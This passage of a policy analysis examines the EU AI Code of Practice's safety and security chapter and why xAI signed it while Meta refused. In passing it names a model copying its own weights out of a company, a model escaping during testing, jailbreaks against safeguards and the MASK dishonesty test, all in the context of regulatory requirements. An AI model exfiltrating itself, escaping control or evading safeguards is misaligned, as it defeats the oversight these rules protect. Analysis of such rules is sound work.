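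The same loss could have contributed to xAI's refusal of the copyright chapter. That refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a heavy burden than it would have been if xAI had signed everything else.

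## The safety and security chapter

The chapter xAI signed is the longest in the Code, with 40 pages and ten commitments. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

### How a signatory decides whether to release a model

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models (Commitment 1 in the European Commission's text). The framework must set out which safeguards the company would need at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework, and review the framework at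 least once a year.

Next, the company identifies the model's risks (Commitment 2). It must always consider four: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes, and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

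The company then analyses each risk with state-of-the-art tests and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). Testers must work at least as hard as a malicious user would to draw out the model's abilities, because a test with simple questions could miss what the model can do with better tools. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

Under Commitment 4, the company defines measurable levels of capability for each of the four named risks and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and add safeguards before assessing the risks again.

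The company chooses these criteria itself but must justify them to the AI Office. The chapter therefore imposes a procedure more than a safety standard, and much of the burden depends on how strong a justification the office requires.

### Safeguards, reports and records

The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions (Commitment 5). The chapter suggests filters, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

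Commitment 6 covers theft of the model's weights. The company must plan for attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It must also plan for insider threats, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. The chapter lists measures such as encryption and background checks, but a company may use alternatives that achieve the same aims.

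By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report justifies the decision to release and describes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim report without delay. The company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release.

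Commitment 8 requires a company to make responsibility for risk clear at every level. It meets the main requirement if a board committee oversees the risks, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors them, and someone such as an internal auditor checks the work. More than a year after the first signatures, the European Commission was still working out how companies should interpret this commitment (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

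Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

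The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Commitment 10, it keeps records of its models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It also publishes summaries of its framework and reports where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Where the chapter goes beyond Article 55

Much of this work follows from Article 55 in some form, since a company can hardly evaluate a model and reduce its risks without a plan, tests and records. Several promises go further:

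| Promise in the chapter | What Article 55 requires | Likely added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators before and after release | Evaluation, but not by outsiders | High, through delay and access to sensitive versions |
| Holding back a model with unacceptable risks | Reducing the risks, with no explicit rule against release | Depends on the company's own criteria |
| Full report to the AI Office at release | No such report | Moderate, since most of the contents come from tests the law already requires |
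| Incident reports within two to 15 days | Reports "without undue delay" | Low until an incident happens |
| Separate executives for products and for risk | Nothing about a company's organisation | Moderate, and higher for a company with informal management |
| Detailed security measures | Adequate cybersecurity | Low, since companies have their own reasons to prevent theft |

Outside evaluation is probably the chapter's most expensive requirement. Before release, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A company is exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, or if it searched early and still found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days.

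Most of the cost is likely to come from delay rather than the evaluators' fees. If a new model would earn a hypothetical company an extra €50 million a month, postponing its release by 20 business days for outside testing would cost the company nearly €50 million. The company could reduce this loss by starting the tests before it finished the model.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must also be able to read any chains of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

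Access to chains of thought is commercially sensitive because competitors can use them to train their own models. In its own framework, xAI described measures to prevent large-scale copying of its models' reasoning.

The incident deadlines require little of a company when nothing has gone wrong, beyond having staff ready to investigate. After an incident, the company would have to report to a regulator before it fully understood what had happened. The chapter softens this by allowing incomplete first reports and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But its commitments apply throughout a model's life, including development before release, so a signatory whose model escaped during testing would find it harder to argue that the incident was research and needed no report.

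### xAI's frameworks before and after it signed

xAI had promised to manage severe risks long before it signed the Code. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it was one of 16 companies to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

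In February 2025 xAI (2025) released only a draft of its *Risk Management Framework*. The draft applied to future models "not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, and xAI promised an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late and 20 days after signing the chapter.

The August framework set two numerical conditions for release. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

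Neither condition matches what the chapter requires. Commitment 4 calls for levels based on what a model can do, such as how far it could help someone make a weapon, but xAI's conditions measured how often the model refused or lied. The critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of catastrophic failure xAI was using it to rule out.

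In December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's law on advanced AI models, which took effect two days later. The revision kept both numerical conditions but adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) is much closer to the Code. It uses much of the chapter's vocabulary and cites it in footnotes.

| The chapter | xAI, August 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
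|---|---|---|
| Four named risks | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | All four, but no separate plan for manipulation |
| Measurable levels of capability | Two conditions, on refusals and honesty | Refers to risk levels without giving them |
| Release only if the risks are acceptable | Expected benefits may outweigh a risk that a test reveals | Same rule as the chapter |
| Independent outside evaluators | Outsiders had tested cyber abilities, but no promise to use them again | No mention |
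| Incident reports within fixed deadlines | "May" notify law enforcement | Will report within the deadlines that laws set |
| Security against capable non-state attackers | Yes | Yes, and against states |

The chapter only requires companies to publish a summary, and lets them leave out sensitive information. The AI Office may have received a fuller version, so the missing details do not prove that xAI broke its promises.

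### Why xAI signed

One explanation is that signing added little to what xAI had to do anyway, since a company outside the Code has to guess at much of what Article 55 requires. xAI was also already writing a framework to meet its Seoul commitments. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the Code formalises some existing industry practices, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models.

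But xAI had more to change than its main competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4. OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing such reports for years. The promises on outside evaluators, incident deadlines and separate risk executives would have required new work from xAI, which it could have tried to avoid by not signing. The claim that signing added little work therefore explains xAI's signature well only if xAI expected the AI Office to demand similar things of everyone.

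An exemption from outside evaluation may have reduced the chapter's burden on xAI. A model can count as a safe reference if its developer placed it on the market before the chapter was published and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. xAI released Grok 4 one day before publication. If Grok 4 was on the EU market by then, xAI could skip outside evaluation for later models that scored no higher on relevant tests and had no other features that made them riskier. But the exemption would cover only models that were not significantly more capable than Grok 4, and xAI was trying to build better ones.

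Elon Musk's views may also explain why xAI signed this chapter. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though he founded xAI the same month. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

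Musk's support for that bill is better evidence than his general warnings, because the bill would have bound xAI too. It also fits xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter. Musk is well known for warning about AI, so rejecting the safety chapter would have made xAI look inconsistent, while rejecting the copyright chapter did not. The signalling value S was therefore probably higher for safety than for copyright, which makes xAI's choice weaker evidence of which chapter costs more to comply with.

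xAI may also have signed without intending to change much, and its earlier record gives some reason to suspect this. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The chapter requires a new risk assessment before a deliberate change that materially alters a model's behaviour reaches users. That could be a burden for a company used to changing its chatbot quickly. However, the posts and the missing report on Grok 4 both came before xAI signed, so neither breached the Code.

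xAI's behaviour in the weeks after signing gives mixed evidence. It published its first model card, a short report on a model's tests and safeguards, together with the August framework. That was an improvement, but the card came six weeks after the release of Grok 4, whereas the chapter requires a report to the AI Office by the time of release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the numerical conditions "near-meaningless" and adds that xAI did not say whether it had met the one on dangerous questions. Many of the steps in the framework were also optional. For example, if xAI learned of an imminent catastrophe, it "may" shut the system down.

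A more serious incident followed in late December 2025 and January 2026, when X users had Grok make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The safety and security chapter lists such images among the risks signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks. The chapter may not have applied here, because it covers only models with systemic risk and xAI's image generator may not have been part of one. Even so, xAI seems not to have thought hard about a foreseeable misuse.

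The dates of xAI's revisions suggest that legal deadlines influenced the company more than its signature did. xAI adapted its framework to California's law two days before that law took effect. It did not adapt the published framework to the Code until 11 months after signing, a month before the Commission could impose fines. But the delay alone does not prove bad faith, because the AI Office had promised to be patient with signatories that needed time.

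The most likely explanation combines these. Signing suited Musk's reputation, and in July 2025 xAI could expect to have a year to do the work gradually before facing fines. The signature shows only that xAI expected the burden to be tolerable at the level of effort it intended to make.

### Meta's frameworks

Meta turned down this chapter too, but never named it among its objections. Comparing the chapter with Meta's own promises can at least show which parts would have been new to the company.

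Meta had also accepted the Seoul commitments, and it published its *Frontier AI Framework* on time, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The framework divided models into three risk classes. Meta would release moderate-risk models, withhold high-risk models until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate, and stop developing critical-risk models if it could not reduce the risk. This resembles Commitment 4, and it was clearer than anything xAI had published by then.

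Meta's framework still differed greatly from the chapter. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control or manipulation. It placed a model in the critical class only if the model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without it. Meta promised to involve outside experts only where appropriate. It also argued that the science of testing was too weak to set definitive numerical limits, whereas the chapter requires measurable levels. A company with this view might reasonably have seen the requirement as premature, although Kaplan did not say so.

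Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, is much closer to the chapter. Meta added loss of control as a risk, promised to publish a report on each major release, and named the executives responsible for risk. It now places a model in the high class if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario, a condition that is easier to meet than the old one. It also promises to review the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been undermined. That promise is worded almost identically to the chapter's, though Meta does not mention the Code.

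Meta also adopted some numerical limits, including a score of at least 40% on MASK for sufficiently capable models. If Meta and xAI score the test the same way, Meta's limit is slightly more lenient than xAI's much-criticised one. Weak limits are therefore not good evidence that xAI in particular was insincere.

Some of these changes probably have more to do with California's law than with the EU's rules. Meta's new framework covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which is the same threshold as California's and ten times the AI Act's. It also covers models trained with less compute if they have unusually dangerous abilities. But a company that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with Article 55, and copying parts of the chapter is an obvious way to do so.

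Meta also appears to do much of the testing. In July 2026 it published a safety report on its model Muse Spark 1.1, which it had rated high risk before adding safeguards and moderate or lower afterwards (Meta, 2026). The research behind such a report would supply much of what the AI Office expects in a Model Report.

Most of the remaining differences concern commitments to outside parties. Meta has not committed to using independent evaluators for every systemic risk or to reporting incidents by fixed deadlines. It promises to publish its safety reports "in a timely manner" and may remove trade secrets from them, whereas a signatory must give the AI Office a report redacted only where national security laws require it. If the chapter's burden explains why Meta still had not signed it in September 2026, these additional commitments are the most likely source, since Meta had already accepted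 much of the rest.

### Open weights

Meta's commitment to open-sourcing AI gave it another reason to hesitate in July 2025. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced Meta's first framework, said that "open sourcing AI is not optional". The chapter does not prohibit companies from releasing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but doing so makes some of the chapter's commitments hard to keep.

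After release, a company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor users' requests for signs of misuse. But once people download the weights, they can run the model on their own computers without the developer knowing. Meta's 2025 framework listed better ways to monitor open models as a subject for further research, and the 2026 version still lists monitoring as an area for future work.

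The chapter partly allows for this. It requires "appropriate" monitoring and suggests methods that also work for open models, such as searching public forums and software repositories, collecting user reports and paying people who find flaws. A company must monitor its model closely in its own products, which Meta could do on Facebook and WhatsApp. The deadlines for reporting incidents begin only when the company learns that its model was involved.

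Withdrawing a model is harder for a developer that releases its weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers can shut off access within minutes if it finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought. A developer of open weights can remove the download page, but it can't retrieve the copies. Under Commitment 4, companies agree to withdraw or recall a model "as necessary", with no exemption for open weights. In practice, a developer can respond by being more certain that a model is safe before releasing its weights, either by using a wider safety margin or by offering the model through its own servers first. Both take time, and the delay is a greater burden for a company whose strategy depends on releasing its weights than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

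Safeguards are also difficult for open models, because users can remove the filters or retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The chapter requires safeguards robust enough for the way the company releases the model, and it lists this kind of retraining as an attack to test for. Researchers have not found a reliable defence against it. For a sufficiently dangerous model, the commitment could therefore amount to an unstated ban on releasing the weights. Meta accepts much the same logic in its 2026 framework, where it promises that before releasing any weights, it will consider attackers who might retrain the model.

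Other parts of the chapter are easier for open developers. The security commitment ends when the company publishes the weights, since there is nothing left to steal. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. Publishing the weights is one way to give outside evaluators access, so Meta would not have needed a special system for them. But the evaluators also need the version with the fewest safeguards, which a company may not have released.

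A developer could also avoid outside evaluation of a less capable open model by comparing it with an older one. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was on the market before the chapter appeared, so it could serve as a safe reference if Meta had no grounds to think its risks were unacceptable. Meta would then have had to arrange outside tests only for models that were more capable or riskier in some other way. As with xAI, this option was least useful for the models that mattered most to the company's future.

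Open weights gave Meta a plausible reason to find this chapter more burdensome than xAI did in July 2025, but Mistral, which also released open weights, signed it. The difficulties mattered less to Meta once it kept the weights of Muse Spark closed in April 2026, so neither copyright nor open weights explains well why Meta had still not signed only this chapter by September.

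## US politics and bargaining with Brussels as other explanations

Meta refused the Code six months into Donald Trump's second term, and nine days before the EU and the United States reached a trade deal. It was also fighting the Commission over other laws, some of which threatened its business far more than the Code did. Either situation could have led Meta to refuse even a code that placed little burden on it. It may have wanted goodwill or protection from Washington, or to push Brussels into delaying the AI Act.

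### Meta's turn towards the Trump administration

During the 2024 election campaign, Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with life in prison if he did anything illegal. After Trump won, Meta quickly tried to improve relations. Schechner and Mackrael (2025), in *Zuckerberg Tries to Enlist Trump in Fight Against Meta EU Ruling*, report that Zuckerberg scrapped the company's diversity team, ended its fact-checking programme and gave a board seat to Dana White, a Trump ally who runs the martial-arts company UFC. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* (2025) adds that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration and paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his account.

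In January 2025, Zuckerberg used Joe Rogan's podcast to ask Trump to stop the EU from fining American technology companies, which he said had paid "more than $30 billion" over two decades (Tech.co's *Zuckerberg Asks Trump a Favor*). Later that month he told investors that the new administration "will defend our values and interests abroad" (NBC San Diego, 2025).

Joel Kaplan, who had just taken over as Meta's policy chief, was well placed to ask for this help. He had served for eight years in George W. Bush's administration (Kroet). At the February event in Brussels where he called the draft Code unworkable, he also said that the US government was prepared to defend American technology companies. He added, "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience" (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). Twelve days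 later, at the Munich Security Conference, he said companies should tell their home government about discrimination abroad, and that Meta would probably do so with Trump (Meyer, 2025, *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions*).

There is good evidence that Meta wanted American help against EU rules, but less evidence that this is why it refused the Code. Meta might have refused as a favour to the administration, to show that it was on the same side. Or it might have refused because American support made refusing safer. Engadget suggested the second motive when it wrote that outmuscling the EU "may seem like a more attainable goal" to Meta with an ally in the White House. This was Engadget's inference, and Kaplan's post did not mention the US government.

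The difference affects what we can infer about cost from the refusal. A favour would make S, the signalling value of signing, negative. Protection would instead reduce L, the cost of complying without the Code, because a company that expects Washington to defend it expects less trouble from the AI Office. Such a company might refuse the Code even if, without American support, following it would have been cheaper.

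### Washington's objections to the Code

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the letter opposed adopting the Code as it stood in the third draft. *Trump Administration Steps Up Pressure On EU Digital Laws* (PYMNTS, 2025) described the letters as démarches, or formal diplomatic protests, from the State Department.

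The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, but neither side published it. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that in the letter the US called the Code excessively burdensome and criticised the AI Act. The US also asked the EU to pause the Act's whole implementation unless the EU addressed American concerns, according to Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). It offered to have its technology experts explain further to EU officials, which suggests that it had specific objections.

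The administration still objected after the final text appeared. At the Washington think tank CSIS on 30 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the EU of holding American companies "over the barrel of a gun" (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*). He said they could sign the Code or face the more stringent AI Act, which the EU had not properly defined. In his account, the EU had turned to the Code because it was unable to implement the Act.

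Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* that a former EU policymaker strongly disputed this account. Kratsios was wrong to treat the Code as improvised, because the Act had provided for codes of practice from the start. The Commission did put some pressure on companies by warning those that did not sign to expect more questions. But Meta had refused to sign twelve days before Kratsios spoke, so American companies had a choice.

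Meta's opposition also predates Washington's campaign. In July 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, Meta said it would withhold a model from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Kaplan rejected the draft Code the following February, about two months before the American letter became public. It is therefore more likely that the administration took up the industry's existing complaints than that Meta took up the administration's. However, none of the reports on the letter says that Meta asked for it.

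In May 2025 an AI Office official told Kroet (2025), in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, that American companies were "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed with the administration. The official had an interest in making the process look healthy, and was describing how companies behaved during the drafting, not whether they would sign. Still, if Washington had been urging companies to boycott the Code, some of them would probably have lost interest by then.

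### The trade talks

The Code appeared at an awkward moment for the Commission, which negotiates trade for the whole EU. Trump had imposed tariffs on European goods in April and was threatening higher ones. These were the main events of that summer:

| Date in 2025 | Trade and other digital laws | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | The Commission says that its digital rules are not part of the talks | |
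| 10 July | | The Commission publishes the final text |
| 12 July | Trump announces a 30% tariff from 1 August | |
| 17 July | Reports that the Commission has delayed a decision on X | The Commission invites signatures |
| 18 July | | Meta refuses |
| 27 July | Trump and the Commission's president agree on a trade deal | |
| 31 July | | xAI announces its partial signature |
| 1 August | | The Commission confirms the Code as adequate |
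| 21 August | The two sides publish a joint statement on trade | |

A supporter of the political explanation could point to mid-July, when Brussels was trying to avoid a 30% tariff and had good reason not to start a quarrel with a large American company. The Financial Times reported that the Commission had postponed its decision on whether X had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Firstpost's *As hope of US trade deal glimmers, EU stalls investigation* (2025), one official told the newspaper that the timing and the trade talks were "all tied up". A company that saw this might well have concluded that the Commission would be slow to punish anyone for refusing a voluntary code.

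The Commission denied any link between enforcement and the talks. MLex also reported a different reason for the delay, which was that officials wanted to get the procedure right in their first major DSA case. The Commission did not slow down the Code itself. It published the text two days before Trump's tariff announcement and confirmed it five days after the deal. Meta's timing can also be explained without politics, since the company gave its answer the day after the Commission invited signatures.

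EU officials insisted throughout that the AI Act was not up for negotiation. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said at the start of July that it was "not part of trade negotiations from our side", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. But two days after the trade deal, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the EU's "attack on our tech companies" would be on the table, according to Haeck, Pollet and colleagues (2025), in *Vague trade deal allows new US attacks on EU tech rules*. They also report that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, feared that giving in on trade would encourage Trump to go after EU legislation next.

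The dispute over digital rules delayed the EU-US joint statement on trade. The Financial Times reported that the US wanted to keep open the possibility of concessions on the Digital Services Act (Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025)). In the final text, the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), both sides promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU specifically gives up only one digital regulation, a proposal for network fees that would make large platforms help pay for telecoms infrastructure.

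The statement does not mention the AI Act or the Code, although it names several other EU laws that Washington disliked, on deforestation, carbon tariffs and companies' supply chains, and promises to ease their effects. Either the US did not press hard on the AI Act or the EU held firm. Brussels Signal (2025) pointed out that the vague wording on digital barriers would still let American officials challenge the Act later. In July 2025, Meta could reasonably hope that Washington would win a delay to the Act, but Washington had not won one by late August.

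### Whether Washington rewarded the refusal

If Meta refused the Code to please Trump, his administration showed little sign of noticing. When an interviewer at CSIS asked Kratsios about American companies that had agreed to follow the Code, he blamed the Commission for pressuring them. He did not criticise the companies for giving in or hold up Meta as an example. He excused the signers, saying that Europe was a big market that American companies wanted to reach.

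Kratsios's account weakens the idea that signing hurt companies politically. He portrayed the signers as victims, so they probably lost little goodwill with the White House. Meta could not have known this on 18 July, but it could have signed later without much risk of offending the administration.

At the end of August, Platformer listed what Meta had done for Trump and what it had received in return. Neither list included Meta's refusal to sign the Code. The benefits it listed included American threats against countries that tax digital services, visa restrictions on foreign officials who limit Americans' speech online, and a trade investigation of Brazil. Zuckerberg had discussed digital taxes, AI and the EU's rules for large platforms with Trump at the White House. Days later, Trump threatened substantial tariffs on countries with digital taxes.

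A journalist's list could easily leave out a private understanding, but many of the measures on this one helped the large platforms in general, as Platformer acknowledges, including companies that had signed the Code. Meta also did not get the favour it probably wanted most at home, an end to the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit against it.

When the Commission fined Apple and Meta in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, a spokesman for the National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion", according to Volpicelli and colleagues. The White House evidently responded when a European decision cost an American company money. But when Meta refused to sign the Code, the Commission did nothing in response that the White House could object to.

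The evidence therefore suggests that Meta was relying on US protection more than doing Washington a favour. Meta had reason to believe that Washington would object if the Commission treated it harshly, and it did not have to refuse the Code to earn this support. But Google and Microsoft could count on the same protection and still signed, so it can explain why Meta felt able to refuse but not why it wanted to.

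### Musk's break with Trump and xAI's signature

Elon Musk was a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign and then led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting project, until late May 2025. Axios' *Musk's erratic June included a $15 million peace offering* (2025) reports that on 5 June Musk posted attacks on Trump's budget bill and called for Trump's impeachment. Within a week he had deleted those posts and written that some of them "went too far". It also reports that he gave $5 million each to a pro-Trump group and two groups supporting Republicans in Congress on 27 June, then announced a new party to compete with the Republicans on 5 July.

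Campaign-finance filings made the donations public on 31 July, the day xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The political explanation is hard to apply to xAI. Musk had just founded a rival party, which gave him little reason to reject a European code to please Trump. But he had also donated $15 million to make peace, and xAI had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in mid-July, both of which gave him more reason to do so. Because Musk's quarrel with Trump could explain either a signature or a refusal, it is poor evidence for the cause of xAI's decision.

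The content of American policy may have mattered more than the personal feud. In a speech on 23 July, Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from. At CSIS, Kratsios referred to this part of the speech. He also called government testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks "critically important", though he did not want such risks to dominate AI policy. Signing a chapter about those risks was therefore less likely to annoy the White House than signing one about copyright.

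A political motive would produce the same choice as a heavy copyright burden. xAI's decision can be used to rank the chapters by burden only if signing each one had about the same political effect, and the speech is a specific reason to doubt that. However, neither xAI nor the White House has linked the speech to the decision. xAI also had its own reasons to prefer the safety chapter, given Musk's long record of warnings about AI.

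Bargaining with Brussels does little to explain xAI's choice. Musk had something to bargain over, since the Commission was still investigating X and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The Conference Board's *EU Intensifies Investigations of X* notes that the merger of X and xAI in the spring could increase the potential fine. The partial signature might have been a gesture of goodwill before the Commission decided the case, but xAI announced it in a post that attacked other EU requirements, which makes that motive less likely.

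### Meta's other disputes with the Commission

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA (Fortune, 2025). The case concerned Meta's "pay or consent" system, which made Europeans on Facebook and Instagram either accept personalised advertising or pay a subscription fee. The fine was small for Meta, but the decision also required it to change the system. Schechner and Mackrael wrote that a free option without personalised advertising would undercut Meta's main source of income.

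The Code mattered far less to Meta's business than the DMA. Fines under the DMA can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $16.5 billion on Meta's 2024 figures, compared with 3% under the AI Act's rules for models. Meta used its political influence accordingly. In the weeks before the DMA decision, its executives pressed US trade officials to fight it, hoping that American pressure would persuade the Commission to weaken its demands on Meta, according to people who spoke to Schechner and Mackrael. Nobody has documented a similar request about the Code.

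The DMA case could still have influenced the decision on the Code. Meyer reports that Zuckerberg had described European fines as "almost like a tariff" on American companies, and volunteering for more European rules would have been inconsistent with that argument. In summer 2025, Meta and the Commission were also still disputing whether Meta had done enough to comply, and the Commission had open investigations of Meta under the DSA. A company with this many disputes may come to see every request from the Commission as part of the same conflict.

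The evidence does not establish that Meta withheld its signature to trade it for leniency in these cases. The AI Office wanted American signatures, and the official who spoke to Kroet in May stressed their importance. But Kaplan did not publicly offer such a trade, and the Commission would have struggled to explain why signing an AI code should excuse a breach of competition law.

Meta's disputes with the Commission continued after the refusal. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA in how they handled reports of illegal content and researchers' requests for data. In December it opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. Both actions came too late to explain the July refusal, though they gave Meta little reason to become friendlier afterwards.

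Meta had also delayed several AI products in Europe before it refused to sign the Code. It postponed its AI assistant there in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it not to train models on Europeans' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. In February 2025 Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, blamed regulation for the slow arrival of the company's AI glasses (Nover, in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). Meta argued that Europeans suffered when products "get delayed or get watered down".

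This record makes Kaplan's warning that over-reach would "throttle" AI in Europe a more credible threat, because Meta had shown that it would go without European users for a time. But the dispute over the assistant was about privacy law, and signing or refusing the Code would not have changed it. Refusing the Code was also a much milder form of pressure than withholding a product, because Meta lost no users and Europeans lost nothing they could complain to their governments about.

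### How a refusal could help to delay the AI Act

Kaplan's post made only one demand, a delay to the Act, which he took from the European companies' "Stop the Clock" letter. The Commission had already declined to delay the Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. By citing the letter two weeks after it appeared, Kaplan renewed the demand and associated Meta with European businesses.

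A refusal could help such a campaign in three ways. The Commission presented the Code as a practical way to follow the Act, and the absence of a leading developer cast some doubt on that. If Meta had signed, politicians could reasonably have asked why it needed two more years to obey a law when it had already promised to carry out detailed measures implementing it. And because the Commission wanted Meta's signature, Meta could offer it later in return for changes.

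This kind of bargaining would change what we can infer about costs from the refusal. Suppose that complying with the Act costs a company 100 a year, whether or not it follows the Code, and that signing brings a benefit of 5. Signing adds no cost, so the company should sign. But if refusing raises the chance of a one-year delay to the Act by eight percentage points, refusing is worth 0.08 × 100 = 8, which is more than the benefit of signing. We could then infer from a refusal that the Act is expensive, but we couldn't infer anything about the cost of the Code.

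The eight percentage points are the weak point in this argument. One company's refusal has little influence if most of its competitors sign, and OpenAI had already announced that it would. A wider boycott might also have backfired by leading the Commission to write binding rules instead. Companies could also campaign for a delay without refusing to sign, as Mistral and Black Forest Labs did.

The campaign eventually succeeded in part. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and the resulting amendment of July 2026 postponed some of the AI Act's duties, but not those the Code covers.

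Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, attribute the package largely to lobbying by big technology companies and their associations. Their analysis mentions both Meta and Google, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. If they are right, Google pursued the same goal after signing the Code, so it is doubtful that Meta's refusal mattered much to the result.

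### Meta's lobbying on the drafts

Meta tried to change the Code before refusing to sign it. In early 2025 it told officials in a confidential paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Agence Europe reported that eight digital industry groups had also complained in January about requirements that were not in the Act.

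The complaint had some substance at that stage, because the second draft went beyond the Act's wording. In Meyer's two examples, companies would have had to disclose how many of a model's parameters are active when it generates an answer, and to make "reasonable efforts" to check whether datasets from other suppliers complied with copyright law.

In February Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the Commission would ease some of the tougher reporting requirements. She said this came from Europe's own wish to cut red tape, not from American pressure. According to Fortune (2025), some of the European lawmakers who had shaped the Act still worried in March that the EU was considering weakening its AI rules because of lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

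Campaigners thought the companies had too much influence over the code. In a joint investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules for advanced AI, as Euronews reported. An article in Tech Policy Press accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The Commission replied that all participants had the same opportunities to take part.

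Meta signed no part of the code, even though companies had won some concessions. The final text dropped the duty to check other suppliers' datasets, and the Commission let companies sign individual chapters, which the AI Office's official had said in May was not yet an option.

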